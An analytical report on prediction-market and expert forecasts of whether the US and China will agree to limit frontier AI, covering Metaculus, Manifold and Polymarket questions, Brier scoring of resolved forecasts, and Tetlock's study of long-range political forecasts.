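A newer Metaculus question is whether the United States and China will agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. In June 2026, its 144 forecasters put the probability at 9%. This is the best single crowd estimate for a deep accord, because it is the most recent and has by far the most forecasters.

Manifold has a stricter question with an earlier deadline. It requires governments, including those of the US and China, to sign an agreement before 2027 that restricts frontier AI research to mitigate extinction risks. Manifold's *AI singularity props* gave this a 6% chance on 10 March 2026, down from 9% three days earlier.

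These deadlines differ, so the table converts each forecast to a yearly chance, assuming a constant risk.

| Event | Date of forecast | Years to deadline | Probability | Implied chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are parties to an AI treaty | August 2025 | 4.4 | 16% | 3.9% |
| Both sign an AI treaty | August 2025 | 4.4 | 26% | 6.6% |
| They agree to limit frontier AI | June 2026 | 2.5 | 9% | 3.7% |
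| They sign limits on research because of extinction risk | March 2026 | 0.8 | 6% | 7.4% |

The strictest event has the highest yearly chance, which can't be right unless the forecasters expected an agreement specifically in 2026. More likely, small markets overprice unlikely events. A trader who bet against a 6% event would tie up 94 units of play money for most of a year to win 6.

The Metaculus figure of 9% is equivalent to 17% over five years. Vaynman and Volpe's record of "dead zone" technologies gives a lower bound for AI of 1.6% to 2.7% for an agreement in any five-year period. The crowd's figure is at least six times as high, so most of its forecast must reflect the present situation rather than that record.

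Other Manifold questions are less useful. *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* gives a 23% chance by the end of 2033, but it has only nine traders. A "coordinated policy" with serious enforcement would also count as a moratorium, even without an agreement. *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) showed a 25% chance by the end of 2027, but nobody had traded on it, so the 25% was not a crowd forecast. An automated system wrote the question and included a rationale for 7%.

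Question titles can be misleading too. Manifold's *Will China and the US become AI partners in 2026*, at 16%, would resolve Yes if Washington lifted its chip controls, even without an agreement. A question about an "international treaty/agreement centered on AI" in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI* requires a legally binding text signed by at least three countries, so a bilateral US–China treaty would not count. The question's creator added the three-country minimum after a user asked whether two would be enough.

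### The market for an AI safety channel

Polymarket ran a question closer to the incident channel, on whether the Trump administration would announce a US–China AI safety channel by 22 May 2026. According to the rule in Struct's *Will Trump announce a US-China AI safety channel*, a "communication channel, dialogue, or alternative formal communication mechanism" on AI safety, risk or governance would count even if it had not yet started, but negotiations and expressions of openness would not.

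The first 11 trades totalled $72, and the price of Yes fell from 65 cents to 38 in about three hours. Polymarket's *Trump-Xi Summit* showed 47% on 13 May, before Trump and Xi met in Beijing. By 18 May, after the summit, it showed 8%, with $11,807 traded in total.

This is surprising because the two governments agreed at that summit to open a dialogue on AI, and the rule expressly covered dialogues. Anyone sure the agreement counted could have bought shares at 8 cents that paid a dollar each if they were right. The low price suggests that traders thought the administration had not announced the dialogue definitively enough. Two days after the deadline, Orrery's *Trump-Xi Summit* listed one of the seven markets on the summit as disputed or awaiting a decision.

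The 8% price was a forecast of how a judge would read the announcement. A forecaster who used it as the chance of a US–China AI dialogue would have been badly wrong, since the first round took place that September.

### What professional forecasters and experts expected

*Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes the first phase of a project by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and Metaculus. The project aimed to estimate whether confidence-building measures, diplomatic steps that reduce uncertainty between rivals, would succeed between nuclear powers, starting with the United States and China. The forecasts in this phase were about the dangers such measures might address, not the measures themselves. Metaculus recruited the forecasters from the top 2% on its site.

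| Event before 2028 | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| China fights in contested territory, with at least five deaths | 27% |
| US puts neural networks in its nuclear command systems | 20% |
| Air or sea incident between US and Chinese forces | 19% |
| China puts neural networks in its nuclear command systems | 15% |
| China tests a nuclear weapon | 8% |
| China abandons its policy of not using nuclear weapons first | 5% |

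The neural network forecasts depended heavily on whether adoption would be detected. The forecasters thought China was more likely than the United States to adopt the technology, but they gave China the lower probability because the question required credible public reporting by 2038, and they doubted that any would emerge from China. One forecaster gave the United States a 60% chance of adoption and a 35% chance that the public would find out, which multiply to 21%. For China the figures were 70% and 15%, or about 11%. The same problem would affect a question about whether China is complying with an AI accord.

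For the question about contested territory, the professionals started with a base rate from past incidents, including clashes on the Indian border and China's earlier territorial battles, and then adjusted for recent events. They debated at length whether the reference class should include the deadly 2020 clash in the Galwan Valley, because it was unclear whether Chinese troops had crossed the line of control.

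Few of the other forecasts include a base rate. The two Metaculus treaty questions had four comments in total in August 2025, and the question about limiting frontier AI had five. Shared technical standards are historically much rarer than general communiqués, according to the automated rationale on Manifold, but it includes no count. Guest's estimate of how long negotiations would take is unusual in listing its reference classes.

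Policy experts mostly state their expectations in words. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* expects a process of at least one or two years that won't lead to a single arms control treaty. It argues that many Chinese agencies have a stake in AI but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models, while the American evaluation process is voluntary and contested. Before the September dialogue, the Center for American Progress wrote that no one should expect it to produce a treaty, which proved correct, though hardly anyone had predicted one.

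### What has resolved

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25, and a 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China party to an AI treaty by the start of 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
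| US–China AI treaty, if the US banned TikTok or forced its sale | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| US–China trade agreement or joint statement before 25 July 2025 | 51% | Yes | 0.24 |

The scores on the two AI questions are nearly perfect but show very little skill. In October 2024, with under three months to go, the Metaculus crowd put the first at 1%. It scored 98.2 on a scale where a 50% forecast gets 0 and certainty in the right answer gets 100. Biden and Xi had made their statement about human control of nuclear weapons six weeks before the deadline, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that this was not a formal agreement. The second question, also on Metaculus, had 11 forecasters. It was one of two versions, and Metaculus annulled the other, which stood at 5%, because the condition about TikTok came true.

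The third forecast isn't about AI, but it was the only hard one of the three. Good Judgment Open (2025), a public forecasting site, asked when the United States and China would next reach an agreement on tariffs or export controls. A joint statement counted if both governments acknowledged it. The crowd's final forecast put 51% on the correct period, 35% on the next one and 11% on the one after. That is better than spreading the probability evenly over the four options, which would have given a squared error of 0.56 on the correct one.

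Polymarket's 8% would score 0.006 if the judges ruled No and 0.85 if they ruled Yes.

Nobody can yet tell whether crowds are good at forecasting AI accords, and finding out will take a long time. Suppose that several agreements each have a true chance of 10%, and that one forecaster always gives 10% while another always gives 20%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by only 0.01 on average, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.06. It would take (2 × 0.06 ÷ 0.01)², or 144, independent questions for the average advantage to reach two standard errors.

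All of these questions about AI accords concern whether governments will sign, join or announce something, not whether an accord will last or whether the parties will obey it.

### Do experts beat base rates?

The best evidence on long-range political forecasts comes from other subjects. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including successful secessions. Some forecasters were subject specialists and the others were highly educated generalists.

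| Subject and period | Always giving the base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear specialists' error was half the base rate's over 25 years and a third of the base rate's over 10. Specialists on borders did no better than generalists, but both groups beat the base rate. Tetlock and colleagues calculated the base rates from what later happened, which no forecaster in 1988 or 1997 could have known, so beating those rates was harder than it looks.

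The nuclear specialists did well because they could tell countries apart. Over 25 years, they gave an average of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't. A base rate gives every country the same figure, and that figure depends on which countries are on the list. Five of the 42 forecasts in the nuclear set came true over 25 years, or 12%, but the rate was that high only because the researchers had chosen plausible candidates. Including all 200 or so states in both years would have cut it to about 1%.

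These results are less solid than they look in the table. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were nuclear specialists. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed status. Forecasters had about a minute per country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, and they accept that sceptics could call the nuclear result a lucky exception.

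An AI accord is probably more like a border change than a nuclear programme. Nuclear specialists knew what a government needs to build a bomb and could look for reactors and enrichment plants. An accord, like many border changes, depends more on what a few leaders decide. If so, an expert on US–China relations would probably do modestly better than a good base rate, but no better than a well-informed generalist. Averaging several people's forecasts is a safer way to improve accuracy. In the study, averaging beat both the base rate and the typical individual, and it helped most on 25-year forecasts.

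Forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too little as the period grew longer. The August 2025 forecasts on Metaculus show the same pattern. If the yearly chance were constant, a 26% chance that both countries sign an AI treaty by 2030 would imply 47% by 2035 and 63% by 2040, but the crowd gave 40% and 50%. Its December 2024 forecasts were close to a constant yearly chance. The 35% it gave for 2030 implied 58% and 73% for the later dates, and it gave 58% and 70%. The change may be a mistake, or forecasters may have come to think that the best chance of a treaty is in the next few years. For accords with deadlines after 2030, a crowd's later forecasts are worth checking against the yearly chance that its nearest one implies.
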